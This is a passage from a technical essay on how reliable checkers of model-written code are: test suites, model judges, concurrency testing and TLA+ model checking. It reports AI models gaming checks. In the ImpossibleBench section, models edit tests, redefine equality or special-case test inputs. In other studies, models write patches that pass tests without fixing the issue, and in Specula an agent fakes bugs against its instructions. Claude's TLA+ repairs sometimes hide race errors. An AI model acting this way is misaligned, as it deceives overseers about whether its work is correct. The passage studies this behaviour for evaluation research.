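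The conflicting results may depend on how much of a failed attempt is worth keeping. Suppose a protocol has 20 places where a model could make a mistake, and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. A fresh attempt is entirely correct 12 percent of the time, so starting over each time takes about eight attempts on average. But a typical draft has two mistakes, and if each repair has an 80 percent chance of removing one and never adds another, fixing both takes 2.5 repairs on average. A short proof based on the wrong idea contains much less that is worth keeping, and showing it to the model may only lead the model to copy it.

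On this account, repair suits a capable model working on a large protocol. Task 3H needed changes to only two of its seven agents, and adding one condition could improve the robot's rules. By the same reasoning, repair should help little when a weak model starts with the wrong design.

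## When the checker is a test suite or another model

TLC examines every reachable state within its bounds, but most code that language models write is never checked this way. Programmers run some tests on it or ask another language model whether it looks right. Both kinds of checker sometimes accept incorrect code. The case for generating many candidates and keeping one that passes depends on how often this happens.

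### How much an acceptance is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is correct, and let *f* be the false-acceptance rate, the share of incorrect candidates that the checker accepts. Suppose for now that correct candidates always pass. Then a share *p* of all candidates are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are incorrect and pass anyway. The chance that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore

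$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

A checker with *f* = 0.02 rejects 98 percent of incorrect candidates. If *p* = 0.05, 1,000 candidates include 50 correct ones and 950 incorrect ones, of which 19 pass. So 50 of the 69 accepted candidates are correct, or about 72 percent. If *p* = 0.001, 1,000 candidates include one correct one, and about 20 incorrect ones pass, so an accepted candidate is correct only about 5 percent of the time.

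Passing the checker multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 1/*f*, which is 50 here. Whether that is enough depends on *p*. For 95 percent of accepted candidates to be correct, *f* must be below about 0.3 percent when *p* = 0.05, and below about 0.005 percent when *p* = 0.001. Katz and Peled's harder searches needed four or five million candidates per success, so a checker with *f* = 0.02 would have passed at least 80,000 incorrect programs for each correct one.

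### Why more attempts do not help

With a perfect checker, more attempts make up for a low *p*. Suppose instead that the checker is imperfect, and that the user generates *N* candidates and picks one at random from those that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a correct one is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s=p+(1-p)f$$

where *s* is the chance that any one candidate passes. The factor in parentheses is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The factor *p*/*s* is the formula from before, and it does not contain *N*. With *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts succeed 63 percent of the time if the checker is perfect. If *f* = 0.02, they succeed 4.8 percent of the time, and further attempts add almost nothing.

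*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. The original tests acted as the checker, and two much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, then showed which accepted programs were correct. For some weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could never catch up by resampling.

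Making more attempts can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and an accepted but incorrect one as a loss of 4. With these values, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free. The exercises still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard ones, on which an accepted program is more likely to be incorrect.

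A test suite's false-acceptance rate also depends on which model writes the code, so it doesn't carry over from one generator to the next. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models on HumanEval, *f* rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more errors among the accepted programs of weak models, because the share of errors also depends on *p*. If a strong model had *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.31, 97 percent of its accepted programs would be correct, compared with 88 percent for a weak model with *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.015.

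Checkers also reject correct code. If correct candidates pass with probability τ, the checker multiplies the odds by τ/*f* instead of 1/*f*. One of Iyengar's examples uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must write patches for 500 real issues from Python projects. With one attempt per issue, an agent succeeded 32.5 percent of the time. When a language model screened the patches first, success fell to 25.1 percent, because the model rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

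### What stronger tests overturn

Researchers can estimate how much incorrect code a test suite accepts by running better tests on code that has already passed. The simplest way is to use existing tests rather than write new ones. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed an issue. When *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests, an average of 7.8 percent of previously passing patches failed.

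Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and generated new tests, some to cover code the old tests never reached and others to catch plausible but deliberately flawed patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or 20 percent, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one task, a patch had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

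*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes tests for each submission instead of each task. An agent lists the task's requirements, looks for one the submission may violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it, and a second model rejects tests for anything the task doesn't require. Across five benchmarks, this process refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions, or 34 percent.

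These figures also give an estimate of *f*. The agents made 8,862 submissions, of which 5,920 were incorrect, assuming that every submission that failed the original tests was incorrect. The original tests accepted 1,545 of these, so *f* was about 26 percent. Because about a third of all submissions were correct, 66 percent of the accepted ones were correct. With the same *f* and a generator with *p* = 0.05, only 17 percent of accepted submissions would have been correct.

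The number of submissions judged wrong depends on how strictly the auditor reads the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a model reviewed 1,344 passing patches on DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks Yao and colleagues used, and judged only 12 wrong. New tests can be faulty too. Rajan had a language model write tests to close gaps in SWE-bench Verified, and 61.9 percent of them failed on the reference solution. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4 percent of the tasks reject some correct solutions.

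### Optimizing against the tests

The false-acceptance rate is an average over the incorrect candidates that a generator happens to produce. A generator that looks for weaknesses in the tests will produce different incorrect candidates. Rajan asked models for patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did it on 57.8 percent with the same tests. These figures include any patch that behaves differently from the reference on some input. In 21.8 percent of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch behaved differently on an input that the issue itself describes.

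Models also exploit tests without being asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by taking coding tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and changing the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require the answer 5 where the description implies 4. The instructions told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass was a false acceptance that the model caused.

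GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54 percent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On contest problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer. Some code counted how many times the test had called it, so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

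Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests failed, as a repair loop does, raised their average success on the honest tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but worsened performance on the honest tasks. Giving GPT-5 the option to hand a faulty task to a person cut its cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent.

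Since these tasks can't be passed honestly, the rates measure how often a model cheats when it is stuck, not how often it cheats in ordinary work. The models also date from 2025, and newer evidence is mixed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven frontier agents took them in 57.1 percent of runs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) observed eight models on 20 coding tasks and concluded that the cheating that users had reported in earlier Claude models no longer appears in recent ones.

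Training could make exploitation more common, because it rewards whatever passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment that trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing about a hundred different tests per exercise.

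On exercises that Zhang had identified beforehand as having weak tests, 45.9 percent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1 percent on the other exercises. About half of these false passes contained real errors, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger suite. False passes did not become more common during training, and the model had made the same kinds of mistake before training. On new exercises, the copy trained with the stricter reward did only 0.2 percentage points better. A correct program and an incorrect one earn the same reward when both pass, so the reward does not favor the incorrect one.

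A model this small may be unable to look for weaknesses in its tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two much larger models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited its checker in 0.6 percent of cases, and a related model with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 percent. One pair of models is only suggestive evidence that a capable model learns to exploit a weak check.

### One run, one interleaving

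Tests are also less reliable for concurrent code because a test fixes the input but usually not the schedule, so each run samples only one interleaving. If each run exposes a bug with probability *q*, then *M* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᴹ, which is the false-acceptance rate for programs with that bug. Ordinary testing gives no way to know *q*, which may be close to zero because an operating system tends to switch between threads at similar moments on every run.

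Probabilistic concurrency testing guarantees a minimum value for *q* by taking control of the schedule. Musuvathi, Burckhardt and Kothari (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, define the depth of a bug as the smallest number of scheduling constraints needed to trigger it. The deadlock in the faulty two-lock protocol has depth 2, because P must take A before Q does, and Q must take B before P does. For a program with *n* threads and *k* steps, and a target depth of *d*, *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) gives the procedure:

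1. Assign the threads random priorities.
2. Pick *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random as change points.
3. At every step, run the thread with the highest priority among those that can move.
4. At a change point, lower the running thread's priority below all the starting priorities.

Each run finds a bug of depth *d* with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{n\,k^{\,d-1}}$$

Roughly, 1/*n* is the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority, and each factor of 1/*k* is the chance that a change point falls on the right step.

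The two-lock protocol has two threads and eight steps, so the guaranteed minimum chance of reaching the deadlock is 1/16. The actual chance is 1/8, because the deadlock occurs if the single change point falls between the starting thread's first and second locks, and one of the eight possible positions does.

For a more realistic program with *n* = 2, *k* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, the guaranteed chance of finding the bug is 1/2,000 per run, so being 95 percent sure of finding it takes about 6,000 runs. For a bug of depth 3, the guaranteed chance falls to one in two million, and the same confidence takes about six million runs.

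Unlike extra candidates, these runs can lower *f*. Suppose every incorrect candidate has a bug of depth 2 that the test's input can trigger. About 7,800 runs per candidate lower *f* to 0.02, and about 20,000 lower it to 0.00005, low enough for an accepted candidate to be correct 95 percent of the time when *p* = 0.001. But for a bug of depth 3, the guarantee still allows 20,000 runs to miss it 99 percent of the time. Musuvathi and colleagues hypothesize that many real bugs, including deadlocks, are shallow.

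The scheduler also cannot expose a bug that the test never exercises. *Fray* (2025) brings controlled scheduling to existing Java tests and can replay an interleaving that failed. Someone still has to write tests in which threads interact, and *ConCovUp* (2026) found that general coding agents do this poorly without tools for analyzing concurrency.

### Concurrent programs written by models

Because of these problems, *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker instead of tests to measure how well language models write concurrent code. They took 43 problems from a textbook and added 72 variations, and 23 language models wrote Java programs for all 115. Java Pathfinder, a model checker that runs on the Java program itself, explored the interleavings up to a time limit and a maximum depth. It checked for deadlocks, data races (unsynchronized access to shared data), crashes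 and threads that never ran.

| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% |

These models are all old now, and current ones would probably do better. Of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failed first attempts, five had deadlocks and seven had data races. Another 15 failed because Java Pathfinder stopped early, for instance when it ran out of resources, so some of those programs may have been correct. Huang and colleagues used a separate check to reject a few programs in the benchmark that avoided every concurrency bug by using only one thread.

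Even this checker accepted some incorrect programs. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that it accepted at the first attempt and found 106 (92 percent) correct. None of the nine errors they list is a deadlock or a data race. For example, four programs passed the wrong variables, and two had threads that never interacted as the problem required. Java Pathfinder checked for general faults and had no specification of what each program was supposed to do.

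If the sample was representative, about 65 of the 829 accepted programs were incorrect. The 23 models wrote 2,645 first attempts. If Java Pathfinder rejected no correct programs, about 1,880 of these attempts were incorrect, and *f* was about 3.5 percent. That is far below the 26 percent estimated for the agent benchmarks, although many of the incorrect programs here were easy to reject because they did not compile.

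Some kinds of parallel code are also harder for models than others. In *From Prompts to Performance* (2026), models did well with OpenMP, a widely used system for parallel programming, but much worse on the conjugate gradient method, an algorithm for solving systems of equations.

### Models as judges

If models were much better at judging code than at writing it, a second call to a language model could replace a test suite. The useful measure of a judge is τ/*f*, the factor by which its acceptance multiplies the odds that the code is correct. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because if a model writes correct code 80 percent of the time, a judge that accepts everything is right 80 percent of the time but filters out nothing.

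Studies from 2025 cast doubt on whether a model can reliably check code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, written by people or by the same eight models. Even the best judge was often wrong about whether a function was correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark of 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers, notes that a model that writes code well does not necessarily judge it well.

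Zhang's more recent measurements suggest that how well a judge detects errors depends heavily on which model made them. The score is AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. All the incorrect programs had passed the original MBPP tests. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 on errors by small models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 0.89. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 on its own errors, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64 on its own.

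To test whether this happens because models are blind to their own mistakes, Zhang had DeepSeek and MiMo judge their own and each other's programs. All four combinations of judge and author scored between 0.59 and 0.64, and neither model judged its own programs detectably worse than the other model did. The uncertainty is too large to rule out a small blind spot, but the main difficulty seems to be that the errors of strong models are hard for any reader to see. This matches the rise in *f* that Iyengar found for tests.

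Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A single call to one judge accepted 93.1 percent of correct answers and 50.7 percent of incorrect ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8. A majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more of both and left that factor almost unchanged. A third of the incorrect answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15 percent if the judges had erred independently. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates to choose from.

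Running code can catch errors that reading it misses. *SolidCoder* (2026) attributes many wrong verdicts to models' habit of simulating a program instead of running it. Its method, which executes the code, improved results on difficult contest problems by 4.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. These problems call for sequential programs, which behave the same way every time they run on a given input. Judging a concurrent program by simulation would require working through many interleavings, and a single run would show only one of them.

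### Combining weak checkers

Several weak checkers can in principle make a strong one. With *p* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.02, a candidate that passes one checker has a 5 percent chance of being correct. If a second checker has the same *f* and makes its mistakes independently, a candidate that passes both has a 71 percent chance of being correct, and a third such checker raises this to 99 percent. But if half of the incorrect candidates that pass the first checker also pass the second, a candidate that passes both has only a 9 percent chance of being correct.

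*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) develops this idea in Weaver, a system that merges the verdicts of many language-model judges and scoring models into one score. Iyengar used that score to pick the best of 4 to 64 answers. On MATH-500, the chosen answer was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent when individual judges chose. On GPQA, Weaver's choice was correct only about 43 percent of the time, worse than a single judge's.

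Since no combination works everywhere, Iyengar recommends measuring a checker's errors on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how many candidates to generate and how many judges to use. In tests on seven benchmarks, plans based on these measurements came within 0.8 points of the best choice, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. For concurrent code, exhaustive checks of small instances could supply some of the known answers.

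The model can also look for a fault instead of giving a verdict, and running the code can then confirm the fault. Yao and colleagues' tests work this way, and *REINS* (Zhang and Pasareanu, 2026) applies the same idea to interleavings. An agent reads the program and forms a hypothesis, such as that one thread may read a variable before another has set it. It turns the hypothesis into constraints on the order of events, and a controlled scheduler tries to produce a run that satisfies them. The agent then refines the constraints until the bug appears or the hypothesis fails.

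A wrong guess by the agent wastes some runs but cannot produce a false alarm about the interleaving, because the failing run is a counterexample. REINS found six previously unknown bugs in real projects, and developers have confirmed three. But if the agent finds nothing, the program may still contain a bug that the agent didn't look for.

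## When the specification or the model of the system is wrong

Even if a model checker never accepts a model that violates its specification, the system can still fail. The checker compares a model of the system with a specification, and people or language models have to write both. They may leave something people wanted out of the specification, or write a model that differs from the code that will run.

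### Three errors that a sound checker does not report

An arbiter that ignores requests and grants the bus to each client in turn satisfies the whole specification of the two-client arbiter. A designer who wanted the bus to stay free when no client needs it would reject this arbiter, but the specification omits that property.

A formula can also hold for the wrong reason. Take the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request from client 1:

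$$\Box(R_1 \to \Diamond G_1)$$

Suppose a mistake in the model means that client 1 never makes a request. R₁ is then always false, and an implication with a false condition is true, so the formula holds whatever the arbiter does, even if it never grants anything. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses a similar example to explain vacuous satisfaction.

The third error is a model that doesn't match the implementation. If the hardware sometimes loses a grant signal but the model never does, even a flawless check of the right formulas won't show what happens when a signal is lost.

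Some notation helps to keep these errors apart. Let *C* be the set of runs that the code can produce, *M* the set that the model can produce, and *S* the set that the specification permits. Model checking establishes that

$$M \subseteq S$$

Let *C* be the set of runs the code can produce, *M* the set of runs in the model, and *S* the set of runs the specification allows. The checker tests whether *M* ⊆ *S*. If that holds and *C* ⊆ *M*, then *C* ⊆ *S*, so the code meets the specification. The checker never examines runs that are in *C* but not in *M*, so it can miss bugs in them. Runs that are in *M* but not in *C* can cause false alarms. If the specification is missing a property, *S* includes runs nobody wants.

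### Testing for vacuous passes

IBM researchers reported in 1997 (quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik) that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

A checker can test for vacuity by replacing part of a formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part was irrelevant.

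| Replacement | New formula | Meaning if the new formula also holds |
|---|---|---|
| ◇G₁ becomes false | □¬R₁ | Client 1 never makes a request |
| R₁ becomes true | □◇G₁ | Client 1 keeps getting grants whether or not it asks |

If □¬R₁ fails, the counterexample is a run in which client 1 makes a request, so the user can see how the arbiter responds.

The alternating arbiter satisfies □◇G₁, so the test flags it, even though it answers every request. Whether this is a problem depends on what the designer wanted, but the warning could lead the designer to notice that the specification has no property about unnecessary grants.

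These tests take little computation. According to a theorem that *LASA* (2025) cites, testing a formula for vacuity takes at most about as much computation as an ordinary check multiplied by the formula's length. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers now run such tests as a standard step, but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites usually used to determine whether an AI agent has finished its work.

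A vacuity test can only check formulas that somebody has written. If the specification of the two-lock protocol required only freedom from deadlock, replacing parts of that formula would not reveal the missing requirement that two processes must not hold the same lock.

### Describing eleven real systems in TLA+

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can write TLA+ models of existing code. Its eleven systems range from 175 to 5,360 lines. They include a spinlock (a lock that waiting threads keep retrying), the leader election in ZooKeeper (which coordinates groups of servers), and the etcd database's version of Raft (a protocol servers use to elect a leader and agree on a log of operations).

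The language model receives the source code and a list of actions to include. Its answer then goes through four tests:

- **Syntax.** A specification that the TLA+ parser accepts scores 100 percent. If only the separate actions parse, it can score at most 50.
- **Execution.** The score is the share of actions that TLC can run without an error.
- **Conformance.** The researchers record runs of the real code. The score is the share of the code's actions that TLC can match to steps of the model.
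- **Invariants.** The score is the share of expert-written safety and liveness properties that hold in the model.

An answer that fails either of the first two tests is not tested further. The table shows each model's best of five attempts. On the spinlock, all four models scored 100 percent for syntax and execution.

| Model | Spinlock: conformance | Spinlock: invariants | Etcd: syntax | Etcd: execution | Etcd: conformance | Etcd: invariants |
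|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 100% | 48% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 86% | 50% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 100% | 50% | – | – | – |

Claude's 69 percent for invariants on etcd is less impressive than it looks, because TLC could run only a quarter of the actions and a model that does very little satisfies most safety properties. This may also help explain why the generated models violated 8.3 percent of safety properties but 41.9 percent of liveness properties across the whole benchmark. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to weak reasoning about time, and often found missing or incorrect fairness assumptions. But models that get stuck early would produce the same difference.

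*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+?*, published by the same research team through SIGOPS in May 2026, reports results for eleven newer language models. Most scored close to 100 percent for syntax, and execution scores ranged from 30 to 92 percent. The leading models averaged about 46 percent for conformance and 41 percent for invariants, although Gemini 3.1 reached 81 percent for invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25 percent overall on each of two distributed systems. The conformance scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the newer test checks each step of a recorded run separately.

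The article blames "textbook modeling" and illustrates it with Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper's leader election, which had two errors:

- A real server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The model added each new vote to a set and kept the old ones, so a server that changed its mind counted twice. This put runs in *M* that are not in *C*.
- When a message arrives from a later election round, a real server first advances its own round number and then processes the message. The model simply refused such messages. This left out of *M* something that the real code does in every election.

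Familiarity with a protocol helped language models write it, as with FloodSet or ordered locks, but it can hurt when they describe a particular program, because the program may differ from the published protocol. Claude's first model of etcd, for example, closely resembled the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper.

### Giving the model feedback from the code

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe an agent system built to avoid these errors. It works roughly as follows:

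1. An agent reads the code, documentation and bug reports, and writes invariants with evidence for each.
2. The agent writes a TLA+ model and adds logging to the code.
3. TLC checks whether the model permits the runs that the logging recorded. If not, the agent repairs the model or the logging.
4. TLC searches the model for violations of the invariants.
5. The agent tries to make the real code follow each counterexample, for instance by inserting delays. If it fails, it reexamines the model and the invariants.

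A model of the system needs to be checked against invariants as well as recorded runs. Recorded runs can reveal that a model permits too little, but a model that permits everything will match any recording. In Kudu's version of Raft, a server that receives new log entries deletes its existing entries only if they conflict with the new ones. One repaired model always deleted them. It matched every recorded run, but it also allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. The model checker TLC caught the error because erasing that entry violated an invariant, one of Raft's basic safety properties.

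A model can pass both tests and still omit a faulty run that nobody recorded. SIGOPS gives the example of a lock operation that received no conformance score because the recorded runs never used it.

The invariants can be wrong too. In standard Raft, an entry is committed only once a majority of servers have stored it durably. MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which is faster. The textbook invariant would therefore flag behavior that MongoDB's designers chose. Specula found the change in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant.

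Cheng and colleagues scored Specula and two simpler agents on five systems that were not in the original benchmark.

| Agent | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| The same with TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
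| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

Specula repairs its models until they match recorded runs, so they score perfectly on conformance partly because they were already corrected against the same kind of test. The TLA+ tools alone made little difference, which suggests that the simpler agents mainly lacked feedback from the running code.

### Starting from a description in English

When no code exists yet, the specification has to come from prose. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on this task, using 205 TLA+ specifications. At best, 26.6 percent of the outputs parsed and 8.6 percent passed TLC.

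These low figures are weak evidence about the strongest models. Twenty-five of the 30 models were open-weight, and the researchers did not try progressive prompting with the five proprietary ones. All the outputs that passed TLC came from that prompting style. Passing TLC also does not establish that a specification matches the description it came from.

*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from much longer documents, the official standards for 14 internet protocols such as TCP and the email protocol SMTP. GPT-5.1 goes through each document three times, to extract the states, transitions and invariants. It can build the model only by calling a fixed set of tools, which reject obvious mistakes such as a transition to an undefined state. A conventional program then translates the model into TLA+. If TLC finds a violation, GPT-5.1 can revise the model up to three times or report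 a fault in the standard.

Ding and colleagues tested this system by planting faults in the standards. They either removed a server's replies, to cause a deadlock, or added a way to skip a required step such as logging in.

| Version of the standard | Runs that reported the expected result |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 36 of 42 reported no error |
| With a planted deadlock | 33 of 42 found it |
| With a way around a required step | 36 of 42 found it |

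The system therefore passed 86 percent of the unaltered standards and 18 percent of the faulty ones (15 of 84). According to the formula for imperfect checkers, a pass multiplies by 4.8 the odds that a standard is free of such faults. The system is therefore useful for screening protocols but far too unreliable to certify them.

GPT-5.1 missed some faults because it left the altered passage out of its model of the protocol, and others because it wrote no invariant strong enough to catch them. Memory of the original standards may also have interfered. In one altered standard, each of two routers had to receive a message before sending one, so neither could start. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Ding and colleagues also tested, wrote a model without this circular wait, and TLC found no deadlock. On three invented protocols, GPT-5.1 found 16 of 18 planted faults, a slightly higher rate than on the real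 ones. The sample is too small to establish that memory caused the difference.

Revising the model after a counterexample is necessary, but it could also remove a correct invariant or repair a fault in the standard without reporting it. For SMTP, GPT-5.1 at first required the client and server to reach their final states at the same moment. This is impossible while the closing message is in transit, and GPT-5.1 correctly dropped the requirement after TLC produced a counterexample. The full system gave the right verdict in 83 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent without this and other corrections.

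People make similar mistakes when they write models by hand. Ding and colleagues compared their output with other researchers' hand-written models and found that the TCP model lacked a transition for closing a connection. The model of NNTP, a protocol for newsgroups, put commands in a fixed sequence, although the standard lets clients send them in any order.

### Reports from practice

Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported in 2015 that TLA+ had exposed serious bugs in the designs of its storage and database services, including one whose shortest counterexample had 35 steps. They missed a liveness bug in one data structure in a lock manager because they had not checked liveness. They also said they did not know whether their code matched the designs they had checked.

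Traces of running code can help show whether a specification matches the code. Kuppe reports in *Validating System Executions With The TLA+ Tools* that traces from about 15 existing tests revealed several errors in a TLA+ specification of CCF, a Microsoft framework that replicates data across servers. That specification had been written after the code. In 2020, MongoDB engineers tried to test whether two of their products matched their TLA+ specifications, as Davis recounts in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*.

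Specula has produced the largest recent collection of bugs. Cheng and colleagues report 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them previously unknown. They reported 89 to developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One was a deadlock in libgomp, the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs. It dated from 2021 and occurs only if an outside thread finishes a task after all the other threads have gone to sleep.

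Of the TLC violations that Specula tried to reproduce, 47.5 percent were real bugs in the code, and 48.8 percent led it to correct the model or the invariants instead. Specula had to repair its models of all 48 systems and revise the invariants for 36 of them.

Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because Specula reproduced every bug in the running code. But an agent wrote the invariants that define a bug, and reproducing a violation does not show that anyone considers the behavior wrong, so the 68 confirmations are stronger evidence than the 249 reproductions. Reproduction itself was unreliable with Sonnet 4.6. In six cases, the agent faked a bug by putting the running system directly into an illegal state, although its instructions forbade this.

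A list of bugs also does not show how many the tool missed, because nobody knows how many these systems contain. Planting faults, as Ding and colleagues did, makes it possible to count the misses, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with two simpler agents on five of the systems. Specula found 62 bugs, Claude Code alone found two, and Claude Code with TLA+ tools found three. The simpler agents also raised seven false alarms between them. Specula cost between 5 and 37 times as much as Claude Code alone, and nobody tested what the simpler agents would find with the same budget. The advantage also depended on the language model, since Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. Across all 48 systems, 49 of Specula's 249 bugs turned up while the agent was reading the code or writing the model, rather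 than through model checking.

Single cases are harder to interpret. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, Erdem (2026) gave a tool the source code and four recorded runs of a small program that uses etcd, but no properties to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a TLA+ model and an invariant about leases, which are time-limited claims. The invariant requires that a response arriving after a client cancels a lease not carry an older revision number than the cancellation. TLC found a six-step violation that matched a still-open bug report from April 2026.

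However, Erdem had written the program to reproduce this bug, and the recorded runs already contained the violation. The case is evidence that a language model can propose a useful property, but not that the tool can find unknown bugs. Erdem says repeating the result on several bugs in different projects would be more convincing.

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, reports in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025) that Claude 3.7 fixed syntax errors, explained counterexamples of more than 20 steps, and translated precise English requirements into TLA+. But when he asked it to propose properties, almost all were trivial, uninteresting or too closely tied to implementation details.

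Claude's repairs could hide the error instead of fixing it. When TLC found an error caused by a race between processes, Claude often suggested declaring races acceptable or assuming they never happen. The first change enlarges *S* and the second shrinks *M*, so either makes the check pass without preventing the race. Wayne's informal trials used a language model that is now old, and the confirmed bugs found by Specula suggest that newer models propose better properties, at least when they can consult the code and its history.

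### Properties that need no specification

Checking for faults that almost no program should have, such as deadlocks, can reduce the risk of a missing property. TraceFix and CONCUR both rely mainly on these checks, which can be reused across tasks.

Checking generic properties still requires an accurate model. Ding and colleagues' system needed no separate invariant to detect deadlocks, yet it found slightly fewer of the planted deadlocks than of the planted bugs that bypassed a required step. If the model restores a missing reply or leaves out the part that depends on it, TLC has no deadlock to find.

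They also miss faults that depend on a program's purpose. Specula found a second bug in libgomp, in a proposed new version of the barrier, a point where threads wait for one another. If a thread cancels the work just as the barrier moves to its next round, some threads stop while the rest continue. This doesn't cause a deadlock, so the checker needed an invariant that a cancellation must survive the change of round to catch the bug.

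### Comparing code, annotations and prose

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tries to catch specification errors by comparing three descriptions of the same program: the code, its formal annotations, and an explanation in English. The Dafny verifier checks that the code satisfies the annotations. For five other comparisons, GPT-4 reconstructs one description from another, and the system tests whether the reconstruction is equivalent to the original.

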